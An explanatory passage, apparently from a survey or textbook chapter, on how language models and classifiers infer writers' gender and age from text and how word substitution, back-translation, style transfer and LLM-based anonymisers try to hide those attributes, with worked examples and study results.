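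Lee showed the models the right answers and then asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, yet it was the least accurate and most confident model in the basic matching test. A model can therefore criticise its own reasoning often and still perform poorly. The explanations could be true, since a model could correctly report that it had used a bad cue. But the models had already seen the right answers, so they could also have produced a plausible reason for the mistake afterwards.

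In the audit by Panda and colleagues, some models wrote that tone shouldn't be taken as a sign of gender and then used it as one. They often gave no real reason for choosing "male", but usually explained "female" by citing a social role or emotional trait. The male guesses may still have had causes that the models didn't state.

A cue can also affect a model's responses even when the model does not use it to identify the writer's group. OLMo 2, one of the smaller models tested by Tonneau and colleagues, never identified users as Black from African American English, but its advice varied more with dialect than the other models' advice did. Asking the model about the user's race would not have revealed this effect.

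A model's citations can be more useful than its explanations because researchers can test them. In Khan and colleagues' system, GPT-4o cites the records behind each guess, and a program traces those records to the original comments. GPT-4o typically cited about 3% of a user's comments. Those comments alone were enough for a correct guess 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. Removing the cited comments also reduced accuracy substantially more than removing random ones. The cited comments therefore mattered to the guesses, but a single comment can contain a disclosure, a topic and a turn of phrase, and these tests don't separate their effects.

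Researchers can also examine a model's internal state. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes a program that predicted the ages of 300 synthetic authors from numbers stored inside a Qwen model while the model processed their comments. The predictions were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The internal state therefore contained information about age, but this doesn't show where in the text the information came from or whether the model would use it when asked for a guess.

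### Editing one cue at a time

A researcher can test whether a cue caused a guess by changing only that cue and asking the model again. Each edit in this invented example tests a different kind of evidence.

| Version | What the edit tests |
|---|---|
| haha my hubby loves the new salon | Original |
| haha my **husband** loves the new salon | Paraphrase choice |
| haha my **brother** loves the new salon | Self-disclosure |
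| haha my hubby loves the new **stadium** | Topic |
| my hubby loves the new salon | Expressive word ("haha" removed) |
| haha my hubby loves the **old** salon | Control: an edit that shouldn't matter |

The third version also removes the affectionate tone of "hubby", so the researcher should compare it with the second version rather than the original. The control shows how much the guess changes when the edit is irrelevant.

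It isn't enough to check whether the label changes. Suppose that three cues each add 1.5 to the score for "female" and nothing else in the text matters. With the logistic formula from the introduction to profiling, the model gives a probability of 98.9%. Removing any one cue lowers this only to 95.3%, and the label stays the same, so it could look as if none of the three mattered. The researcher should instead measure the change in log odds:

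effect of a cue = log [p / (1 − p)] with the cue − log [p / (1 − p)] without it

where p is the probability that the model answers "female". If the model doesn't report reliable probabilities, asking the same question many times gives an estimate. In this example, the formula gives 1.5 for each cue.

In a real model, the effect of one cue may depend on the others. "Hubby" might matter a lot in a text about football and hardly at all in one that already mentions a wedding dress. Researchers can test this by creating texts with every combination of two topics and two styles, and by adding cues to neutral texts and removing them from revealing ones. They would need many texts by writers of both genders, and readers to check that the edited versions still sound natural and have the intended meaning.

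The same edits can test the model's explanations. If an explanation names "hubby" as the main cue, replacing "hubby" should change the guess more than replacing "salon". If replacing "salon" has the larger effect, the explanation is wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

Lee's happiness answers would suit this method. A researcher could rewrite the teenager's answer casually and the hockey answer formally, without changing what either says, and show the model one answer at a time. If formality makes a writer seem older, the model's age estimate should fall for the teenager's answer and rise for the hockey answer. To test the effect of subject matter, the researcher could keep the hockey answer's casual style but replace the season tickets with a school dance.

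## Hiding gender and age by replacing words

Writers who want to hide their gender or age can make the same kind of edits that researchers use to identify which cue caused a guess. Obfuscation means changing a text to make an attribute of its writer harder to infer. Its simplest form is lexical substitution, in which a program replaces individual words without changing the rest of the sentence.

### How a program chooses the words

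Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała (2021), in *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild*, describe a typical procedure, based on an existing program called TextFooler:

1. Delete each word in turn, measure how far the score for the writer's true gender falls, and rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. For the highest-ranked word, list possible replacements. These can be words with similar embeddings, or words that a language model predicts for that position.
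3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the text too much, judged by comparing embeddings of the old and new versions.
4. Keep the replacement that lowers the score most. Stop if the prediction has changed, and otherwise go on to the next word.

Suppose a woman writes "my husband made the yummy soup", and a profiler uses the linear score from the introduction to profiling. The invented weights are +0.4 for "my", +2.0 for "husband", −0.3 for "the", +0.9 for "yummy" and zero for the other words, with b = −0.1. Deleting "husband" lowers the score by 2.0 and deleting "yummy" lowers it by 0.9, so the program starts with "husband". The replacements "partner" and "tasty" have weights of +0.1 and −0.2.

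| Version | Score | Probability of "female" |
|---|---|---|
| my husband made the yummy soup | 2.9 | 95% |
| my husband made the **tasty** soup | 1.8 | 86% |
| my **partner** made the yummy soup | 1.0 | 73% |
| my **partner** made the **tasty** soup | −0.1 | 48% |

Replacing "yummy" with "tasty" changes the writer's style but still tells the reader the same thing about the soup, while replacing "husband" with "partner" removes the information that the writer is married to a man. The score measures both edits the same way, as a difference between two weights.

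Replacing "husband" with "hubby" would keep the sentence true but probably leave most of the score unchanged. Replacing it with "wife", which has a weight of −1.5, would change the prediction in one step but make the sentence false. Embeddings often place "husband" and "wife" close together because people use them in similar sentences, so an automatic similarity check may accept the swap.

### Tweets and Yelp reviews

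In *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, Reddy and Knight (2016) tested word substitution on 945,951 Twitter users and 432,983 Yelp reviewers, with equal numbers of men and women. They inferred gender from first names. They trained a profiler on 45% of the users and the substitution program on another 45%, and tested on the rest. The profiler was a logistic regression on word counts.

The program never consulted the profiler. It used its own data to measure how strongly each word *w* was associated with each gender *g*:

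association(w, g) = log [P(w, g) / (P(w) P(g))] / −log P(w, g)

The program then subtracted one gender's value from the other's. If a word was more typical of the writer's own gender, it looked for replacements that were more typical of the other gender and similar enough in meaning and grammar. From these it chose the one that best fitted the neighbouring words. It made every replacement it could find, even after the prediction changed, so the table doesn't show the fewest changes needed.

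| Minimum similarity | Twitter, words changed | Twitter, accuracy | Yelp, words changed | Yelp, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 69.7% | 0% | 74.7% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 62.1% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 48.4% | 4.6% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 22.2% | 12.7% | 8.1% |

On Twitter, changing about one word in 17 reduced the profiler's accuracy to chance. On Yelp, changing one word in 164 lowered accuracy by 36 points, but oddly, changing more than seven times as many lowered it by only another four. When Reddy and Knight used the strictest setting to exaggerate the reviewers' actual gender, accuracy rose by less than two points. They don't explain the difference.

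No independent readers judged the edited texts. Reddy and Knight's own brief inspection suggested that most substitutions, such as "buddy" for "friend" and "goood" for "good", preserved the meaning, but others, such as "paninis" for "burgers", did not. The program also changed "My wife and I" to "My husband and I". They rated this change as "somewhat" similar in meaning and fluency, although it makes a false claim about the writer's life.

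### Short texts with few cues

In *Turning Attacks into Protection*, Li, Chen and Wu gave their program more help by letting it check the profiler's answer and confidence after each change. The program could also misspell words. The profiler was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, and the blogs came from the Blog Authorship Corpus. For age, the profiler only had to distinguish teenagers from adults.

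| Prediction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average length, words | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, tweets | 62.3% | 15.6% | 14 | 1.7 |
| Gender, blogs | 69.2% | 8.2% | 36 | 3.2 |
| Age, blogs | 72.9% | 18.6% | 54 | 6.5 |

The method needed to change only one word in 64% of the tweets on which it succeeded. A 14-word tweet often gives a profiler little evidence for either gender. In one example, the profiler labelled a tweet "male" with 52.8% confidence. Changing "like" to "love" and "joker" to "jokor" changed the label to "female", with 86.6% confidence.

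Li and colleagues thought age seemed harder to hide than gender. On the blogs, the program changed about 12% of the words to hide age and 9% to hide gender, and it succeeded less often for age. That fits earlier evidence that age is closely tied to topics such as school, but the two experiments used texts of different lengths.

Fifteen volunteers found 82.5% of the altered texts readable, compared with 84.7% of the originals. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how close the altered texts were in meaning to the originals at 2.99 on average. The edits therefore did little harm to readability, but readers noticed some change in meaning.

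### Choosing words with one model and testing on another

Most writers can't query the profiler they want to avoid, and don't know how it works or what data its owners used to train it. Emmery and colleagues therefore chose replacement words using a substitute profiler, a simple logistic regression that a writer could train at home, and tested the changed text on other profilers. This measures transfer, which is how well changes chosen against one model work against another.

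The test set had 200 documents of up to 100 tweets each, 110 by men and 90 by women, so always guessing "male" would be right 55% of the time. The two target profilers were another logistic regression and N-GrAM, the Groningen system that won the 2017 PAN competition. N-GrAM also counts strings of characters. Both were trained on Twitter users whose gender crowd workers had labelled. The substitute was trained on the same data, on users who had stated their gender in tweets, or on tweets in hate-speech collections.

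The table gives results for replacements proposed by BERT, which filled in each gap without seeing the original word. It could replace at most 50 words per document. The "checks" are the tests for part of speech and meaning.

| Data used to train the substitute | Target profiler | Original text | Replacements without checks | Replacements with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
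| | N-GrAM | 94.0% | 8.5% | 72.5% |
| Self-report tweets | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 12.0% | 76.0% |
| | N-GrAM | 94.0% | 42.0% | 89.0% |
| Hate-speech tweets | Logistic regression | 88.5% | 41.5% | 64.0% |
| | N-GrAM | 94.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% |

The fourth row shows the most realistic case for a careful writer, because the researchers collected the self-report tweets in less than a day and the target profiler differs from the substitute in both data and design. Replacing words without checking grammar and meaning lowered accuracy from 94% to 42%. With the checks, accuracy fell only to 89%, so the profiler misclassified ten more of the 200 documents. The paper's claim that its method pushes profilers below chance therefore depends on leaving out the checks.

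The checks may not explain the whole difference, because Emmery and colleagues list the stopping rule only for the checked BERT versions. That rule ends the process as soon as the substitute's prediction changes, when the text may still contain plenty of evidence for another profiler. For example, if replacing "yummy" with "tasty" lowers the substitute's score by 1.1 but the target's by only 0.2, the substitute may switch to "male" while the target still predicts "female".

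Six readers judged excerpts from the unchecked versions, three for each of the two substitutes trained on outside data. They said whether each excerpt had been altered and picked one suspicious word. For the self-report substitute, they spotted 95% of the excerpts with synonyms chosen from embeddings, but only 62% of those with BERT's replacements. They weren't asked whether the meaning had stayed the same. In one excerpt, BERT turned "i need another job asap" into "i need another guy man", which sounds natural on Twitter but changes the subject completely. All the readers who judged that excerpt thought it was unaltered.

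In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) found better transfer on single sentences. Their program mainly replaced words and short phrases with paraphrases, though it could also alter grammar and add misspellings. A logistic regression trained on separate data chose among the resulting versions. They tested the chosen versions on two neural networks that took words as input and a third that used style features such as word length, punctuation, function words and parts of speech.

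| Target profiler | Gender, Yelp, before | Gender, Yelp, after | Age, blogs, before | Age, blogs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reads words | 83% | 47% | 62% | 40% |
| Convolutional network, reads words | 82% | 46% | 63% | 42% |
| Network using style features | 75% | 60% | 59% | 50% |

The style-based profiler lost 15 points on gender, less than half as much as the other two. Replacing words changed the writer's vocabulary more than the features this profiler counted, which left much of its evidence intact.

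Twenty people compared 400 altered Yelp sentences with the originals and rated their similarity in meaning from 0 to 5. The average rating was 2.7, and only 24% of the ratings were 5. The researchers then corrected 100 altered sentences by hand, changing as little as possible to restore the meaning. The three profilers were still 31, 26 and 10 points less accurate on the corrected sentences than on the originals. A writer who corrects the program's output could keep much of the protection, at least for single sentences, where a profiler has few other cues.

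### Newer data from Reddit

A proper test of transfer needs many writers, long histories and varied subjects. For *SOBR*, Emmery, Miotto and colleagues (2024) collected 235.6 million Reddit posts from 2021 and 2022 for this kind of work. They took gender and age from notes such as "(F34)", which Reddit users often add when telling a personal story, and removed these notes from the samples they prepared for training. Other disclosures, such as "I'm a ...", are harder to find and may remain.

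Because each post is linked to its forum, researchers can train a profiler on some subjects and test it on others, even for the same writer. On a sample with equal amounts of text by men and women, a simple word-based classifier predicted gender with an F1 score of 79.3%. On a random sample, none of the three classifiers scored above 57.7% at sorting writers into five age bands. The paper proposes using the corpus to test obfuscation but doesn't report such a test.

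The master's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Stylometry Using TextFooler* (Yang, 2024) tests TextFooler on an unpublished Reddit dataset with the same kinds of label. TextFooler could query the profiler, a trained version of BERT, and change at most 10% of the words.

| Prediction | Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 234 | 79.9% | 38.9% | 7.1% |
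| Age, three groups | 216 | 76.9% | 31.9% | 8.9% |

Accuracy fell by 41 and 45 points, but the thesis's abstract mistakenly gives the accuracies that remained as the size of the drops. Four participants judged ten texts and recognised only a third of the altered ones, but the sample is too small to show that the changes were hard to notice.

Synonyms can preserve the evidence of a writer's gender. In one of the failures, a woman had written that she was a "first-time mom" and that her husband needed time to prepare. TextFooler correctly picked out the important words but changed "mom" to "momma" and "my husband" to "my hubby", and the profiler still labelled her a woman. Yang concluded that only antonyms would have worked, but "first-time parent" and "my partner" would also have removed these clues without stating anything false.

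### Retraining the profiler

In all these tests, the profiler stayed the same after the text was obfuscated. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) calls this kind of profiler static, and calls one that has been retrained on obfuscated text adaptive. An attacker who obtains the obfuscation program can run it on labelled texts and retrain the profiler on the output.

Whether retraining helps depends on how the program makes its choices. In an invented example, 100 women and 100 men each describe a meal once, using either "yummy" or "tasty".

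| Rule | Women writing "yummy" | Men writing "yummy" | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obfuscation | 80 | 30 | 75% |
| Everyone imitates the other gender | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Everyone writes "tasty" | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Everyone chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Under the second rule, a fixed profiler that treats "yummy" as female would be wrong every time, so the obfuscation would look like a complete success. But if the profiler were retrained, it would learn the reversed pattern and always classify the writer correctly.

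The same problem affects real results below 50%. In Reddy and Knight's strongest Yelp test, the profiler was right 74.7% of the time on the original reviews and 8.1% of the time on the altered ones. Someone who knew that every reviewer had used the program could reverse the profiler's answers and be right 91.9% of the time. If only 37% of reviewers used the program and nobody could tell which ones, the profiler's overall accuracy would be about 50%, and reversing every answer wouldn't help. SOBR argues that obfuscation should aim for chance accuracy, partly because a writer may not want to be placed in the opposite group.

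Gröndahl and Asokan tested the effect of retraining the profiler, using two bloggers they called Alice and Bob. When the program chose paraphrases to make each sound like the other, the original profiler recognised 36% of Alice's altered sentences and 52% of Bob's. After retraining, it recognised 88% and 92%. When the program chose paraphrases at random, the original profiler recognised 74% and 89%, but retraining lowered these figures to 47% and 38%. Random choices therefore protected the bloggers less at first but more after retraining. The test measured how well the profiler recognised two individuals, so it doesn't show how well the approach would hide gender.

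Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) also studied identity in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*. Existing obfuscation methods reduced the success of attribution by 20–30%, but by only 5–10% after the attribution model was retrained.

Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024), in *DP-MLM*, tested retraining for both gender and identity. Their program replaces every word except very common ones such as "the", and chooses each replacement partly at random from a language model's suggestions. In their example, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The kitten slept on the pillow". A setting called ε controls the randomness:

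P(w) ∝ exp(ε u(w) / 2Δ)

Here *u(w)* is the language model's score for the word *w*, and Δ is the most a score can vary. The program often picks unlikely words when ε is small and nearly always picks the most suitable word when ε is large. The table gives F1 scores for predicting the writer's gender in about 36,000 Trustpilot reviews and the writer's identity in Yelp reviews by ten people.

| Prediction | Original text | ε = 10, fixed | ε = 10, retrained | ε = 250, fixed | ε = 250, retrained |
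|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 69.6% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| Identity | 87.2% | 13.7% | 62.4% | 50.8% | 74.1% |

Retraining recovered much of the signal for identity but none for gender. At ε = 10, there was probably little gender signal left to recover. Three profilers trained on the output of another heavily randomised method all scored 58.1%, which is what each would score by giving the same answer for every review. Common words were still in place at ε = 10, so these words seem to reveal very little about gender in a single short review. The replacements also destroyed most of the meaning, and the altered reviews scored 0.10 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. At ε = 250, the replacements made more sense but hid little.

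A profiler that is a large language model may not need retraining. The prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) tells the model to consider all the information in a person's Reddit comments as well as the language used. Such a model could recognise "schkool" as "school", or infer from a later mention of "his beard" that "my partner" is a man. None of the substitution tests described here included such a profiler. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) reports that many newer defences use language models to rewrite whole passages.

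### Topical words that stay in the text

Reddy and Knight found that their program defeated the profiler even though it mostly left topical nouns unchanged. In a linear score, new evidence for one gender can outweigh old evidence for the other without removing it, so this result doesn't show that topic contributes little to gender prediction.

Suppose that a woman's topical words contribute +1.0 and her expressive words +0.8, for a total of 1.8. The program replaces the expressive words with others that contribute −1.2. The total falls to −0.2 and the profiler classifies her as male, although her topical words still contribute +1.0. If the profiler is then retrained and no longer uses expressive words, the total rises to 1.0 and it classifies her as female again.

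Reddy and Knight had also removed the most difficult topics from the Yelp data. They left out reviews of any business with at least five reviews if more than 80% of its reviewers were of one gender. These reviews contained many words such as "pedicure" and "barber", and the researchers thought it would be "futile" to try to hide the writer's gender without distorting the message. The Yelp results therefore apply only to businesses that both men and women review. The researchers couldn't filter the tweets in the same way.

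In other experiments, edits hid topical words from the profiler but not from readers. Li and colleagues' program changed "school" to "schkool" in a teenager's post. Readers can still see that the post is about school, but a profiler that doesn't recognize the misspelling loses the cue. A spelling checker would restore the original word. BERT's change from "job" to "guy", by contrast, removed the topic itself and left a sentence that readers accepted as natural. Both kinds of edit count equally towards a fall in accuracy.

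None of these studies reports separate results for paraphrases, changes of topic and withheld facts. Researchers could compare them by running the program three times on the same texts, allowing only one kind of edit each time, and retraining the profiler after each run. If retraining restored the accuracy lost to paraphrases but not the accuracy lost to topic changes, writers would know that better synonyms were not enough to hide their gender and age.

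## Rewriting style while keeping the content

A program that replaces single words leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged. A full rewrite can also change the grammar, spelling, punctuation and order of ideas, so it could in principle remove every trace of the writer's style. But a rewritten post about a school dance is still about a school dance, and that subject is evidence of the writer's age.

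### The limit on a faithful rewrite

Information theory gives this limit an exact form. The mutual information I(A; T) is the average amount by which reading a text T reduces a reader's uncertainty about an attribute A, in bits. It is the same quantity as the information gain of a word, applied to a whole text. Let M be the message of the text, and suppose that a reader can always work out M from T. Then

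I(A; T) = I(A; M) + I(A; T | M)

The term I(A; M) is what the message reveals about the writer. I(A; T | M) is what the wording, such as "hubby" instead of "husband", adds for someone who already knows the message.

To derive the equation, imagine a reader who receives the message first and the text afterwards. By the chain rule of information theory, this reader learns I(A; M) from the message and then I(A; T | M) from the text. But the reader could have worked out the message from the text anyway, so the total is the same as for someone who receives only the text. The equation also holds for a rewritten text T′ that keeps the message, and mutual information is never negative, so

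I(A; T′) ≥ I(A; M)

A perfect rewrite can remove every clue to the writer's gender and age that comes from the wording, but the clues in the message remain unless the message itself changes.

In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men each write one post about a pleasant afternoon at a salon or a stadium. Some of the posts begin with "haha".

| Post | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Salon, with "haha" | 56 | 6 |
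| Salon, without "haha" | 14 | 24 |
| Stadium, with "haha" | 24 | 14 |
| Stadium, without "haha" | 6 | 56 |

Based on these counts, a profiler does best by answering "female" whenever a text contains "haha", and it classifies 160 of the 200 writers correctly. If a program deletes every "haha", the profiler can still use the place to guess.

| What the rewrite keeps | Information about gender | Best possible accuracy |
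|---|---|---|
| The place and the wording | 0.355 bits | 80% |
| The place | 0.119 bits | 70% |
| Only that the afternoon was pleasant | 0 bits | 50% |

"Haha" alone provides 0.278 bits, but deleting it removes only 0.236 bits because the place already provides some of the same information. Style and content overlapped similarly in the blogs. In the 2009 analysis, adding style features to content words raised accuracy by only 1.0 point for gender and 2.2 points for age, so a rewrite that removed all the style features but none of the content words would have lowered a retrained profiler's accuracy by about that much. A real rewrite could lower it further by also removing "haha" and "lol", which were counted as content words.

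The last row of the table shows that the limit depends on what counts as the message. A strict definition includes every fact in the text, while a loose one includes only what the writer needs to get across. For example, a woman who asks how to bake a cake for her husband's birthday would get the same recipe without mentioning a husband. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) applies this idea by removing only the clues that the writer's purpose doesn't require.

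The limit describes the best possible attacker, one who knows how women and men write and how the program rewrites their texts. A particular profiler may do much worse, so even if its accuracy falls to chance, a better one may still find the information in the text.

### Translation into another language and back

In back-translation, a program translates a text into one or more other languages and then back into the original one. Translation systems are designed to reproduce a text's message rather than its writer's favourite turns of phrase, so some of those phrases disappear. *Style Obfuscation by Invariance* (Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała, 2018) traces the idea to 2000, when Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi saw that machine translation might conceal style but thought the systems of the time were too weak.

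In *Personalized Machine Translation*, Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) found that original texts carry a clear signal of the author's gender, which both human and machine translation obscure. They regarded this as a defect and looked for ways to preserve the author's gender traits in translation.

Back-translation has had mixed results as a defence. *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation* (Adelani, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared it with five style-transfer models on three datasets. Back-translation lowered the prediction of gender and race by up to 22%, while the texts kept 95% of their usefulness for other tasks. It also needed no training data, since anyone can use an existing translation system.

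Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, had less success with age. They sent 745 sentences from the Blog Authorship Corpus through Google's translation service, by way of German and French and, in longer chains, Spanish, Finnish and Armenian. The most effective chain lowered an age classifier's F1 score only from 0.90 to 0.81. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different attributes and texts and "up to 22%" describes the best case. But given the limit, we would expect a weak result for age, because a good translator turns "school" into "Schule" and back into "school", and words like "school" are among the best evidence that a writer is a teenager.

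### Style transfer trained against a classifier

Shetty and colleagues' own system, A4NT, learns to make a teenager's sentence look like an adult's, or a woman's like a man's. Ordinary translation systems learn from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody has a large collection of sentences that a teenager and an adult have each written in their own way. A4NT therefore learns from two networks that compete:

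1. A rewriting network reads a teenager's sentence, turns it into a list of numbers, and produces a new sentence from those numbers.
2. A classifier judges whether the new sentence looks like an adult's.
3. The rewriting network adjusts its weights to fool the classifier, and the classifier adjusts its own to tell rewritten sentences from real ones.

With only these steps, the network could turn every sentence into the same typical adult remark. Shetty and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. One compares numerical representations of what the old and new sentences mean. The other, called reconstruction, penalises the network if the original sentence is hard to recover from the new one. They also tested a version of reconstruction that favours fluent sentences.

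The table gives results for whole blogs. Meteor is an automatic score that compares the words of two texts, allows for synonyms, and equals 1 when the texts are identical.

| Version | Age, F1 | Age, Meteor | Gender, F1 | Gender, Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Comparison of meanings | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Reconstruction | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
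| Reconstruction and fluency | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| *Random guessing* | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | – |

For age, the versions that fooled the classifier most also changed the text most. An F1 score of 0.08 is so far below chance that an attacker could do well by reversing the classifier's answers, as in Reddy and Knight's strongest Yelp test. Shetty and colleagues also tried ten other age classifiers, trained only on ordinary blogs. On the most fluent version, their average score fell from 0.85 to 0.53, which is about chance. The protection therefore also worked against unfamiliar classifiers, but Shetty and colleagues didn't test one trained on rewritten text.

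Many of the changes affected only style. The network turned "yeh, it's just goin ok here too!" into "alas, it's just goin ok here too!" When the subject itself was the clue, it changed the facts:

| Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| i had an interesting day at skool. | i had an interesting day at wedding. |
| i'd tell my wife how much i love her | i'd tell my crush how much i love her |
| i do believe all you need is love. | i dont think all you need is love. |

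A4NT often replaced "school" with "work", "class" with "office" and "dad" with "husband". Shetty and colleagues conceded that there was no obvious way to hide the writer's age in such sentences without changing these words. In terms of the equation, A4NT got below I(A; M) by changing the message.

Readers judged the rewrites more favourably than these examples suggest. They rated A4NT's version closest in meaning to the original for 59% of the 745 sentences, and Google's back-translation closest for 44%, with ties counted for both. But A4NT won automatically whenever it left a sentence unchanged, which it had learned to do when the classifier was already unsure. At the setting used for this comparison, the age classifier still had an F1 score of 0.79. The comparison therefore shows only that A4NT can preserve meaning when it hides little, since it did not cover the settings that brought the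 classifier below chance.

### Removing the style without imitating another

Emmery and colleagues (2018) thought that A4NT's errors came from its goal. The easiest way to make a woman's text look like a man's is to swap a few strongly gendered content words, such as "husband" and "wife". They proposed making the text neutral instead, so that a classifier could only guess the writer's gender.

Their network also converts a sentence into a list of numbers and back. During training, a small classifier learns to recognise the style from the numbers. Networks normally learn by adjusting their weights to reduce an error, but here a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the classifier's signal before it reaches the part that produces the numbers. That part therefore learns to make the classifier fail, while also learning to keep what the network needs to rebuild the sentence.

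The method was tested on five English versions of the Bible, not on gender or age. With five versions, chance accuracy was 20%. Four readers rated the meaning of 20 sentences from each system on a scale from 1 (broken) to 3 (intact).

| Text | Classifier accuracy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | – |
| Rewritten in the style of another version | 8.0% | 1.88 |
| Neutral rewrite | 38.3% | 2.12 |
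| Neutral rewrite with random noise | 24.6% | 1.35 |

The five Bibles should have been easy for a program to rewrite because they all have the same content. I(A; M) is therefore close to zero, and a perfect rewrite could have reduced accuracy to chance without losing any meaning. The network came close to chance only when the researchers added random noise to the numbers, and the readers then found most of the meaning damaged. Even without noise, "the young ox will take his rest" became "an ox shall take his work". These losses came from the network's weakness, not from the limit on rewriting, which would apply even to a perfect network.

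In *Style Pooling*, Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) tried to move everyone towards a shared style. They trained a separate language model on each age group's writing and combined the models to decide which rewritten sentences to favour. Their "intersection" method averages the models' probabilities for a whole sentence, which favours wording that most groups use. Their "union" method takes the lowest probability at each word, which in practice mixed markers from different groups. For example, intersection changed "it was so fricken hilarious" to "it was so utterly hilarious", while union dropped the noun from the plain "these were common phrases" and produced "these were common!!".

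They could also make the intersection method avoid revealing words. Each word *w* gets a score based on its rates of use in the different groups:

s(w) = (highest rate − lowest rate) / highest rate

A word scores 0.75 if teenagers use it 8 times per 10,000 words and adults use it twice, and 0 if both use it equally often. The program subtracts a multiple of this score when it chooses each word.

In an artificial test, the researchers divided restaurant reviews at random into three groups and misspelled different common words in each. The intersection method corrected 99% of the misspellings, and a classifier could then do no better than guess which group a review came from. On real blogs, with equal numbers of sentences by teenagers and adults, it did much less:

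| Text | Accuracy for age | Predictions over 75% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 14.2% |
| Intersection | 64.2% | 14.0% |
| Intersection, strongly avoiding revealing words | 59.8% | 2.5% |

The difference is most likely due to content. The misspellings were unrelated to what the reviewers wrote about, but Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suggested that the classifier for the blogs may have relied on their subjects, which a change of style left in place. The classifier did become less certain, which could matter if a profiler acts only on confident predictions.

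When the program strongly avoided revealing words, it also removed content, because the score treats a topic word like "homework" the same way as a slang word like "fricken". The researchers checked this with a classifier that separated students from people in the arts. With occupations and ages balanced, its accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.2%. It therefore lost about 60% of its advantage over chance, while the age classifier lost about a third. The figures come from different samples, but they give no evidence that the program hid age more than it damaged the rest of the message.

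### Polishing by a language model

Many people already let a language model rewrite their texts, usually to improve them rather than to hide anything. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) studied how this affects the signs of a writer's identity. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished texts that people had written before the release of ChatGPT. On a scale where 1 means identical, 87% of the similarity scores between the original and polished texts were above 0.95. Across datasets and models, the variation in writing complexity fell by 21–50%.

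Polishing therefore does some of what style pooling was meant to do, with far more fluent results. But the gender differences in articles and in words about social life mostly remained, and gender classifiers became more likely to predict "male". A style that language models treat as neutral may be closer to one group's writing than another's, a danger that Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick had also raised about any "central" style. The shift could help hide a woman's gender from a fixed classifier, but it could make a correct guess more likely for a man.

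The similarity scores also say little about individual facts, because they compare embeddings, which may hardly change if "husband" becomes "wife".

### One model guesses and another edits

A writer can instead ask a language model to look for whatever gives an attribute away and change that, whether it is style or content. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built such a system after showing that GPT-4 could profile Reddit users. It works in rounds:

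1. One model guesses the writer's attributes from the text and explains which clues it used.
2. Another model receives the guesses and explanations, and removes those clues or makes them more general.
3. The first model tries again on the new text, without seeing the old one. The process stops when it can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers tested it on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, each with at most about 700 words. They used GPT-4 for both roles and as the final attacker. They compared the results with those of Microsoft's Azure anonymiser, the masking tool from the earlier study.

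| Text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by Azure | 66.3% |
| Edited, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Edited, five rounds | 41.6% |

The figures combine eight attributes, including age and sex, and the GPT-4 system beat Azure on each. An attacker would still guess some attributes correctly if every clue were removed, because a random guess at someone's sex is right about half the time.

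Fifty people rated edited versions of synthetic posts. The scores run from 0 to 1, and "usable" is the share of versions that readers would accept as replacements in an online conversation.

| Version | Readability | Meaning preserved | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| One round | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Two rounds | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Three rounds | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

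The edited posts stayed readable, but each round removed more of their meaning. An automatic measure combining readability, meaning and overlap with the original words also fell each round, though after five rounds it was still above Azure's 0.76.

When GPT-4 edited the texts without the guesses, five rounds of editing protected privacy less than two rounds with them. Without them, a model may fail to detect that "shoulder pads" points to a particular decade.

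That clue comes from one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a synthetic post by a 45-year-old who remembers high school in the late 1980s:

| Round | Some of the clues in the text | Guesses for age |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "'98 graduation", Spice Girls, Madonna, "the late 80s" | 43, 44, 45 |
| After one round | "graduation back then", Spice Girls, "pop icon", "my youth" | 38, 40, 42 |

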